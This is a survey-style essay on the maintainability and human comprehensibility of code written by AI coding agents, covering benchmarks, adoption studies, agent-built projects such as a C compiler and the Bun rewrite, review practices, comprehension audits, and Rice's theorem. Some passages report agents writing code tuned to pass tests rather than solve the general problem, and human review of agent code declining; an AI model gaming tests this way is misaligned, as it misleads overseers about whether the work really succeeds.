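*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 sets of changes apart. Starting from the older version, an agent had up to 20 rounds to make the code pass the newer version's tests. Chen and colleagues then compared the successful results with the code the projects' developers had written. Of 20 models from eight companies, 15 beat the developers more often than not on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse than the developers on the maintainability index.

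### What the maintainability index counts

The index goes back to work by Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister in the early 1990s. Tools use slightly different versions, and a common one is:

```
index = 171 - 5.2 x ln(V) - 0.23 x G - 16.2 x ln(L)
```

L is the number of lines, and ln is the natural logarithm. G is the cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through the code, which is one plus the number of decisions. V is the volume, which is the number of operators and values in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. Many tools multiply the result by 100/171 to get a score out of 100, and some add a bonus for comments.

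The two power-of-two programs can serve as a test. Written as a function, the halving loop has four lines, two paths, and 13 operators and values, 8 of them distinct. The & expression has two lines, one path, and 7 operators and values, 6 of them distinct.

| | Lines | Paths | Volume | Index out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving loop | 4 | 2 | 13 x 3 = 39 | 75 |
| & expression | 2 | 1 | 7 x 2.58 = 18.1 | 84 |

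As with Cognitive Complexity, the & expression gets the better score. Length dominates the formula. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 11.2 points on the original scale, not counting the effect of the added volume, while one more decision lowers it by 0.23. It would take 49 more decisions to match one doubling. The index also doesn't account for what names mean, whether comments are true, or whether a line depends on a distant one.

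Chen and colleagues also found that the models changed fewer lines than the developers had. They suggest that the developers' extra lines went into better structure. That is possible, but the developers' version contains all the project's work from those months, including work the tests don't cover, while the agent only had to pass the tests. Tools also commonly compute the index file by file, so an agent that adds new code to existing files will score worse than a team that creates new ones. A count of wins and losses also doesn't show the size of the difference. The result is consistent with the unnecessary complexity that Ye and colleagues noted, but on its own it is modest evidence that the models' code was harder to maintain.

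### Projects that adopted a coding assistant

Scores for single functions can't show what happens to a project after months of use. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a file containing instructions for the agent. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The projects were typically small, with a median of three contributors.

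Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others, so comparing them with random projects would mislead. For each month, He and colleagues fitted a formula that estimated how likely a project was to adopt Cursor, based on its age, number of active users, stars (bookmarks from other users), proposed changes, reported problems and other activity. The formula included each of the previous six months separately, because a growing project and a shrinking one can look the same at a single moment. The researchers then matched each adopter with the three non-adopters that had the most similar estimates and the same main programming language, which produced 1,380 comparison projects.

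The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose the average number of warnings from an automatic code checker develops like this:

```
                    before    after    ratio
adopters              100      150      1.50
matched projects      100      115      1.15

estimated effect: 1.50 / 1.15 = 1.30, or 30% more warnings
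```

A model fitted only to projects and months without Cursor predicts how each project that adopted it would have developed otherwise, given the project's size, age and number of contributors. The estimated effect is the difference between that prediction and what happened.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, they added 29% more lines and made about as many sets of changes as before. Warnings rose by 30% and total Cognitive Complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be chance. In a further analysis, projects with more warnings and complexity appeared to add fewer lines later, so slower work in later months may have offset some of the early gain.

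The matching is careful, and the two groups developed similarly in the months before adoption, but the matching can't rule out every other cause. A team may adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large, in which case the burst of new code would have come anyway. He and colleagues also don't know how much each team used the tool or which language model it chose. Some of the comparison projects probably used other assistants, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever people were already using. The data end in August 2025, and He and colleagues warn that the pattern may not persist as the tools improve.

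*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked individual changes that AI tools had signed, for example as a co-author, in public Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects with at least 100 stars. According to Kadam's (2026) review of the field, *Beyond Passing Tests*, most of the problems that a code checker found were signs of poor design, and a substantial share of them were still there in the latest version. However, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* did not compare these changes with ones that people wrote alone, and programmers also leave many warnings in their own code unfixed.

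### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of repeated changes more directly, using 36 tasks that each unfold in three to eight steps. One task asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches for patterns in a program's structure, the fourth can correct what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later. At each step, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of its reasoning and no tests.

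Orlanski and colleagues avoided the maintainability index because it merges different problems into one number. They measured two separately. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either copies of other lines in structure or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten separate paths. A function counts in proportion to its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its number of lines:

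```
one function with 20 paths and 100 lines:     20 x 10 = 200
ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each:  10 x (4 x 5) = 200

erosion = 200 / (200 + 200) = 0.5
```

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The function handled seven options with nearly identical pairs of conditions, and the model never moved the repeated code into a separate function. No agent passed every test in any task. The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps, though an early mistake counts against every later step. It passed all the tests for the new step at 28.1% of the steps.

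The table shows averages for some of the 15 models and for 473 Python projects on GitHub, which range from hobby code to major frameworks. The last two columns come from runs in which the prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid.

| | Erosion | Verbosity | Erosion with quality prompt | Verbosity with quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | | |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
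| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | | |
| GitHub projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | | |

Newer models did not consistently write less eroded code. OpenAI's improved considerably over its older ones on this measure. Anthropic's did not, although Opus 4.7 is the newest of the three.

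The comparison with GitHub projects is less reliable than the comparison between models. The researchers drew their patterns of wasteful code largely from agents' mistakes, so the list may miss habits typical of people. They also report that verbosity grew about seven times as fast per step in the agents' programs, and erosion five times as fast, but a step in the benchmark is a whole new feature, while a set of changes on GitHub may be a one-line correction. The share of histories in which erosion rose at all, 77% for agents and 53% for the GitHub projects, depends less on step size. The agents also had no one to review their code or ask for a cleaner version, as many real projects would.

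### Other people changing the code

None of these measurements directly shows whether other people can change the code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase, without an assistant. The researchers published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

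The study found no consistent difference in how easily the second group could work with the two kinds of code. This is the most direct evidence on maintainability here, and it is more reassuring than the warnings and complexity scores. But the participants made only one addition to one application, and the person who wrote the first version had supervised the assistant and could correct it. The result may not apply to an agent that extends its own code eight times without anyone reading it, or to a project after a year of such additions. A sample of this size could also miss a modest difference. The assistants dated from 2025 or earlier, and agents now write much larger pieces of code at once.

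In a study by Watanabe and others, cited by He and colleagues, maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 proposed changes written with Claude Code. The developers had chosen which changes to submit and may have tidied them first. Accepted code may also have needed cleanup during review, since Orlanski and colleagues cite several studies in which reviewers routinely removed unnecessary functions from agents' code. Projects usually record whether code passed its tests and was accepted, but not whether it was easy to change a year later.

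### Asking for cleaner code

The simplest way to get more readable code is to ask for it in the prompt. Ye and colleagues gave Claude-4.6 16 versions of the prompt for each of 328 small problems. Compared with a bare request, adding a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid raised the code's readability score. When they removed one part at a time from the full prompt, only removing the function's signature, the line that fixes its name and inputs, made a difference. All the parts of the prompt together accounted for less than 30% of the variation in scores.

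The quality prompt in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment had a larger effect. With it, GPT 5.5's erosion fell below the average of the GitHub projects, and its verbosity came close to theirs. However, the prompt warned against much the same habits that the verbosity measure counts, so some of the improvement may be specific to that measure. GPT 5.5 also passed all the tests less often, at 9.2% of the steps, down from 14.8%. Quality started higher but still declined from step to step in most cases.

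A second remedy is to let the model revise finished code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026), GPT5.1 rewrote 230 Java snippets five times each to make them more readable. The model changed a lot in the early rounds, renaming variables, splitting code into more functions and removing comments. It changed little in later rounds, even when the researchers had first replaced the names with meaningless ones or deleted the comments. Prompts that focused on names sometimes made the model switch back and forth between two choices.

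Peitek and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a stable standard for readable code. Human readers may not share that standard, and some of the comments the model removed may have explained something that isn't clear from the code. Every round of rewriting occasionally broke a program. If one function in 200 broke each time, a single pass over a program with 2,000 functions would introduce about ten faults. That is a good reason to stop after the first round or two, when most of the improvement has happened.

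### Adjusting the model from inside

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, changed the model's internal state instead of its instructions. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave the model pairs of snippets that differed in one respect, such as clear and obscure names, and subtracted one list from the other. The main direction of these differences roughly corresponds to "clearer names". Adding a multiple of that direction to the model's lists as it writes code pushes it towards clearer names without retraining.

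They did the same for more comments and for simpler control flow. If two directions overlap, strengthening one also changes the other, so they chose three directions at right angles to each other. A user could then strengthen or weaken each one separately.

The method worked on three models with 13 to 14 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama), which are small and old by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues mostly measured readability by asking the model itself questions, such as whether a snippet had good names, and did not ask human readers. They also showed that the adjusted models gave readable snippets a higher probability relative to unreadable ones, which is closer to what a user would want. Correctness fell by between 0.28% and 0.95% at the recommended settings, but this was measured with multiple-choice questions about which of four programs is right, so it may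 not match the share of generated programs that fail.

Their target for comments is also doubtful. One of the examples of good commenting is a comment on a one-line function, and it only restates what the code does: split a string into words, reverse them and join them again. Ye and colleagues would probably count this comment as redundant. They found redundancy mainly in models' code, and more comments like this one would make the problem worse.

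### What survives a fair comparison

Many techniques call a model several times, which gives it more chances to produce something good. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and tested the main methods against best-of-n, a simple baseline, using the same number of calls. In best-of-n, the model generates several independent answers, and the one that automatic checks rank highest is kept.

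Kadam ran ten techniques on four models, with 4, 8 or 16 calls each. Best-of-n matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-revision, review by a second model and searching for examples in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons, on measures it had not selected for, such as complexity and ratings by other models. With a single call, asking for quality increased the number of warnings and left complexity almost unchanged. This seems to conflict with the improvement in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, but most of Kadam's tests used short tasks, where a program has little room to erode.

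Feeding the checker's warnings back to the model reduced them further than best-of-n did. But another model that judged the resulting code rated it lower for all four models, so some of the fixes probably removed warnings without improving the code. On one set of short problems, the method also lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points. That loss did not appear on contest problems published after the models' training, and Kadam suspects the models had already seen the older problems.

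In a larger comparison on a single model, Gemma 4 31B, 51 of 66 published techniques improved their main target compared with one ordinary answer. Only one technique was clearly better than best-of-n, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse. This is one researcher's work, and a different way of ranking the answers might change some results. Still, it gives strong reason to doubt reported gains, including those from repeated refactoring, that weren't tested against a baseline using the same amount of compute.

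Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones generally wrote more maintainable code, by the same kinds of automatic measure. Their programs did not run more efficiently. On about four in ten tasks in a set of real projects, the strongest models wrote code that worked but was insecure.

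## Who understands a codebase that agents wrote?

Scores and code checkers describe a program's text, but they don't show whether anyone responsible for the program could explain it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' knowledge of the program is the main product of programming, and that the text and documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory of something can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

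He based this largely on two cases. In the first, one group had written a compiler and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated text, written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation described at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

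The second case was a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it since the design stage, and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated program text. Other groups, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly ran into difficulties that these programmers could clear up easily.

According to Naur, programmers with a theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. The shop's program multiplies prices by 100 in one file and divides by 100 in a distant report. Its bank expects amounts in each currency's smallest unit, which for yen is the yen itself, so if the shop started selling in yen, a price of 500 yen would go out as 50,000. A programmer who knows why the multiplication is there would remove it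 for yen and change the report to match. Someone who doesn't might divide by 100 just before the payment, which would correct the charge but leave the next reader a third line to connect with the other two.

Naur thought that no document could fully carry a programmer's theory of a program. The programmer has to see when a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he argued that nobody can reduce seeing such resemblances to rules. In his account, a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, but he also wrote that a revived theory would be costly and might differ from the original. The second claim is easier to defend, because the mathematicians who studied AlphaEvolve's hypercube program worked out a theory of it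 from its text and output, although no person had ever had one.

### Agents that start from the files

A coding agent works from its context, the text it has received or read during a session. When the session ends, the agent's reasons for its choices are lost unless somebody saved them. The next agent has to work from the files, a situation Naur thought hopeless. Employees of the companies that make the agents wrote the three best-documented accounts of large projects built this way, and all three projects went well enough to be written up.

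Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic that Simon Willison, a software developer, dates to February 2026. Carlini set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes and progress files. To claim a task, an agent saved a small text file named after it, and the others then chose something else. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the agents' environment.

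The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust. It can build a working Linux for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents couldn't write one small part needed to start Linux on ordinary PC processors, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. This resembles the decay of the compiler Naur described, though it took days instead of years.

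Chris Lattner, who began the LLVM compiler project, read the code and its history soon afterwards. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) found a standard textbook design with very good design documents and terms that any LLVM developer would recognise. He also found choices that seemed intended to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem. He concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite, and thought its reported bugs confirmed this.

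Lattner's review came out within two weeks of Carlini's account, much less time than anyone would need to read 100,000 lines closely. He could judge the program quickly because he already had a theory of compilers and the agents had followed conventions he knew. That knowledge would have helped him much less with an unfamiliar design. He attributes the conventional design to models reproducing what is common in their training data, and he saw nothing new in the compiler.

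### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, used up to 64 agents at a time, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

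Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and had it write the answers into a guide. One agent then translated each file, and two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the translator's reasoning. Sumner read the guide, monitored the agents' output, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. He also read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side, but doesn't say how much. The finished change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, he could have read only about a tenth of it in the 11 days, even reading day and night.

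Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, and that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. He had asked for a close translation partly so that the team could still maintain it. Naur would probably have expected this to work, because the people who had the theory of the program were still there and the program's structure had hardly changed. Bun is therefore weak evidence about whether people can understand programs that agents design from scratch.

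The translation from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions, or bugs in things that used to work. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, an assertion is a check that stops the program if a condition is false. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust leaves debugging assertions out of the released program, along with any code inside them. One of these assertions contained a call that added a file to a list, so the released version stopped adding it. A reader who knew the Zig code would be more likely to miss this.

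Another regression came from a storage block with a size of 64 instead of the original 2,048. An agent had used 64 as a temporary value and said so in a comment. The change lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. The comment was true and easy to understand, but the value still passed review by two agents and more than a million individual checks in the test suite.

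Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19, and that the Rust version also fixes 128 older bugs. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and he says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found that it contained an unreleased version of Bun, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the Rust version.

### Legible to agents first

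*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that an OpenAI team built from scratch without any person writing code. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's Codex agents, which produced about a million lines in five months, including tests, documentation and internal tools. By February 2026, hundreds of people inside the company had used the product. The agents' work went through roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. People on the team may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing.

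Lopopolo says the team arranged the code first of all to be legible to Codex, by which he means that an agent can find what it needs and work with it. Since an agent can't see a decision that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head, the engineers moved such decisions into the project's files. A file of about 100 lines directs agents to design documents and plans that include a log of decisions. One agent regularly searches for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. Each area of the product has six layers in a fixed order, and an automatic check rejects code that depends on a layer out of order.

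Most of this would help people too. A log of decisions records some of the reasons that Naur thought only programmers' minds could hold, and fixed layers make it easier to guess where something is. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the project, accepts that such arrangements can make some of developers' experience explicit but says "they can only go so far." Lopopolo acknowledges that the code doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences, but says this is fine if the code is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents. He doesn't report whether a newly hired engineer could explain part of it without asking an agent.

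The code also drifted, because agents copied weak patterns already in it. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up. They then wrote down general rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether such a program will stay coherent over years.

### Review after output doubled

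Those projects were unusual. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary work at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They calculated the rise in output from the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months. Hao He also led the study of projects that adopted Cursor.

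| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The developers reached the target after ten months, though AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed an increase of about 1.46 times to AI. They warn that the exact size is uncertain because the developers chose when and how much to use it. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the higher count didn't come from making pull requests smaller.

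The company's pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 and its reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11% to about 32%, which means their number rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment. People seem to have spread about the same amount of close attention over much more code.

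The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and don't measure maintainability. They also don't measure whether people understand the code. Review is one way a second person learns how code works, but an approval without comment is little evidence that the reviewer learned this.

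Automatic review may not help developers keep up with the volume of code. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. Some organizations have stopped trying to keep up. The paper quotes an instruction the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

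### Asking the people responsible

In 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran randomized experiments at Anthropic on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. They found that using AI impaired the developers' ability to understand concepts, read code and debug, without making them significantly faster on average (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

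*Echoes of AI* found that people could extend AI-assisted code about as easily as other code. This is compatible with the Anthropic experiment's result on what authors learned, because a program can be reasonably easy to work on even if the person who submitted it knows less about it than an author used to. The Anthropic experiment studied people learning something new, so it may exaggerate the effect on a team like Bun's, which already knew its program well.

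Bodkin and colleagues collected statements by people at the companies building AI. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to." These are individual remarks, but they describe unread code at companies that depend on it. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen.

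In a proposed comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display the work but not to produce answers. The questions cover what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed, which is close to Naur's account of having a theory of a program. For every important aspect, at least one person has to be able to answer, or the company must pause any release that depends on the work until somebody can. When an author leaves, the people who continue the work get a limited time to show that they understand it.

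An audit of this kind needs only a random sample of a company's projects. If a quarter of the projects would fail, checking 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires checking 90. Bodkin and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no published scheme for overseeing advanced AI requires such evidence. Their paper proposes a design but reports no results, and auditors might disagree about how much understanding is enough. Still, the audit would measure people's knowledge directly, unlike counts of reviews or complexity scores.

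### Code as a trained model

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a post on X that sufficiently advanced agentic coding is essentially machine learning. An engineer writes a specification and tests, and agents keep changing the code until it satisfies them. The engineer then deploys the code without inspecting its internal logic, much as people use a neural network without reading its weights, the numbers learned in training. Chollet therefore expects the code to have the same problems as machine-learning models, including overfitting, where code fits its tests too closely and fails on other inputs, and shortcuts that work only under the test conditions.

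The compiler fits this description fairly well. Its agents worked until the tests passed, and Lattner found choices that seemed to serve the tests. Bun's agents also worked towards a test suite, but people had built that large suite over years, and the agents had the old code to copy. Machine-learning researchers usually keep some data out of training to check the model on examples it has not seen. A team can similarly withhold tests from its agents, as Bursuc and colleagues did when they evaluated language models.

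One reply to Chollet is that people can still inspect the code and test it in parts. When all 16 of Carlini's agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest. If Linux then worked, the new compiler was mishandling one of the files given to GCC. If it failed, he could narrow the search by giving GCC more of the files. This let the agents find different bugs in different files without anyone understanding the whole compiler. The method depended on having a trusted compiler to compare with, and most new programs have no trusted equivalent.

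Another reply is that a person's theory of a program never covered every line. Reverse engineers read only the parts that matter for their goal, and few of the people who work on a large program have read all of it. An engineer who knows the layers of OpenAI's product, the purpose of each layer, and where the rules are may have enough of a theory to direct changes. But on a conventional team, somebody had usually written each part and could answer questions about it, while a project where agents also review the code may contain parts that no person has read.

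Some projects, such as SQLite, a database program built into most phones, avoid the problem by refusing code written by agents. SQLite's developers have long accepted very little code from outsiders, partly to keep the program in the public domain, so their policy is not good evidence that agents write code people can't understand. It does help the people responsible for the program stay familiar with its code.

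### Unread and unreadable

The evidence from these projects is mostly about code that nobody has taken the time to understand. Lattner could follow the compiler, and Sumner's team traced its own regressions to particular lines and could explain them in a few sentences. Finding the temporary value of 64 only required someone to read the code. An organization can deal with unread code by reading more of it or choosing which parts to read. It is a different problem if a competent person has had enough time and still can't predict what the code does or change it safely. None of these accounts describes such a case, but none was an attempt to find one.

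Code that nobody reads can become hard to understand. At OpenAI, a million lines arrived in 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines each, and the engineers merged an average of 3.5 a day per person. Reading them carefully would take each engineer about six to twelve hours a day. If code keeps arriving at that rate, most of it will stay unread however clear it is. Later agents will build on it, and the reasons for early choices will become harder to recover where nobody recorded them.

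Naur advised discarding the text of a dead program and letting new programmers solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving it. Agents have made rewriting much cheaper, at least when a team has tests that don't depend on the old code, as Bun did. But Naur recommended starting again partly because the new programmers would build a theory as they worked. When agents do the rewriting, people build that theory only if they follow the work closely enough to learn from it.

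## What does Rice's theorem rule out?

No tool can take any program and any specification and always answer correctly whether the program meets the specification. This limits how far automatic checking can replace reading when nobody has time to read a program. The result follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, though the theorem is easy to overinterpret.

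### The halting problem

Rice's theorem builds on an older result about programs that never finish. The halving loop from the power-of-two task is one of them when it starts from zero. For the following program, nobody knows whether it always finishes:

```
def collatz(x):
    while x != 1:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            x = x // 2
        else:
            x = 3*x + 1
```

If x starts at 6, it becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, where the loop ends. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop ends for every positive whole starting number. Nobody has proved this or found an exception.

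The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. In a paper published in 1937, Alan Turing proved that there is none. Suppose someone had written such an algorithm as a function halts(p, x), where p is the text of a program. Anyone could then write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
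```

The last two lines loop forever. When contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if halts answers that it stops, and it stops if halts answers that it doesn't. Either answer is wrong, so halts can't exist.

### The theorem and its proof

A semantic property depends only on the function a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input and the inputs on which it never finishes. "Returns yes exactly for the powers of two" is a semantic property. "Contains a loop" is not, because it depends on the program's text. "Finishes within a million steps on input 5" is not semantic either, because a fast and a slow program can compute the same function. A tool can decide this property by running the program for a million steps. A semantic property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one doesn't.

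By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. Any algorithm that tries will give a wrong answer or never answer for at least one program.

The proof shows that any such algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program is a correct test for powers of two. To find out whether some program p stops on an input x, write a new program with p and x built in:

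```
def t(n):
    p(x)
    return n > 0 and (n & (n-1)) == 0
```

This program runs p on x, ignores the result, and then tests n in the usual way. If p stops on x, t is a correct test for powers of two; otherwise, t never returns anything. The tool's verdict on t therefore reveals whether p stops on x, and the tool needs only t's text, so nobody has to run t. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every p and x, so the tool can't exist.

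The same construction works for other properties. If we replace the last line with any program that has the property, t will have the property exactly when p stops. This assumes that a program that never returns anything lacks the property. If such a program has the property, as with "never returns a wrong answer", the proof uses the opposite property, since a tool that decided one would decide the other by swapping yes and no.

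Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for all programs whether two of them compute the same function, or whether a program meets a given specification. A language model is also a program, so no future model will be able to answer these questions for all programs either.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so people can still prove things about a particular program. For instance, the halving loop finishes for every positive whole number, because each pass makes the number smaller and a positive whole number can't keep shrinking forever. The Collatz program has no such obvious measure of progress, since x sometimes grows.

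A tool can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". Type checkers, which look for mistakes such as adding a number to a piece of text, do roughly this. A type checker will object to these lines:

```
if x * x < 0:
    return "a" + 1
```

No whole number has a negative square, so the faulty line never runs, but the checker doesn't work that out. It rejects some harmless programs so that it never accepts one with this kind of mistake. Vericoding requires a proof with each program, which avoids the theorem's limit because an algorithm can always check a given proof.

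The theorem also doesn't apply to a language in which every program finishes and inputs have a limited size, because a tool could run the program on every input. Many questions about real computers are also decidable in principle, because their memory is finite. A tool could run a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state of the whole memory, after which it would repeat itself forever. But even a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. If inputs can be any size, some questions are undecidable even when every program finishes. For example, consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program p on a fixed input x for n steps, and returns 1 if p has stopped by then and 0 if not. It always finishes, but deciding whether it returns 0 for every n would again solve the halting problem.

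Finally, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to legibility, because legibility is not a semantic property. If the halving loop and the & expression both accept only positive numbers, they compute the same function and share every semantic property, yet one is much easier to explain. The Collatz program is short and easy to follow, but nobody knows whether it always stops, while a program with thousands of dull lines may be easy to prove correct. The theorem also applies equally to code that people wrote, so it gives no reason to think that synthesized code is less legible.

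### Programs and neural networks compared

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then, in the common ReLU design, replaces a negative result with zero. Verifying such a network usually means checking whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. The region might contain every image that differs only slightly from a particular photo, and the forbidden output might be the wrong label.

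Take a network with one input x between 0 and 3 and two units, whose output is y = ReLU(x-1) + ReLU(1-x). Can y exceed 1.5? A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | above 1, up to 3 | x - 1 | 2 |
| off | on | 0 up to, but below, 1 | 1 - x | 1 |
| off | off | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So the answer is yes, for example at x = 3. Once we know which units are on, the network is just a weighted sum, and a standard method quickly finds the answer. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to show that the problem is in NP, meaning that a fast method can confirm a "yes" when given the right hint, which here is the list of units that are on. Without that list, a tool may have to try up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 x 10^90, for a network with 300 units.

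The problem is also NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in NP, and no known method is fast in every case. An earlier argument that it is in NP used the input itself as the hint for checking a solution, which fails because an input could have endlessly many digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the corrected result to every activation function made of straight pieces, and notes that none of the known algorithms scales to large networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that the problem is in NP by translating the network into a formula of linear inequalities.

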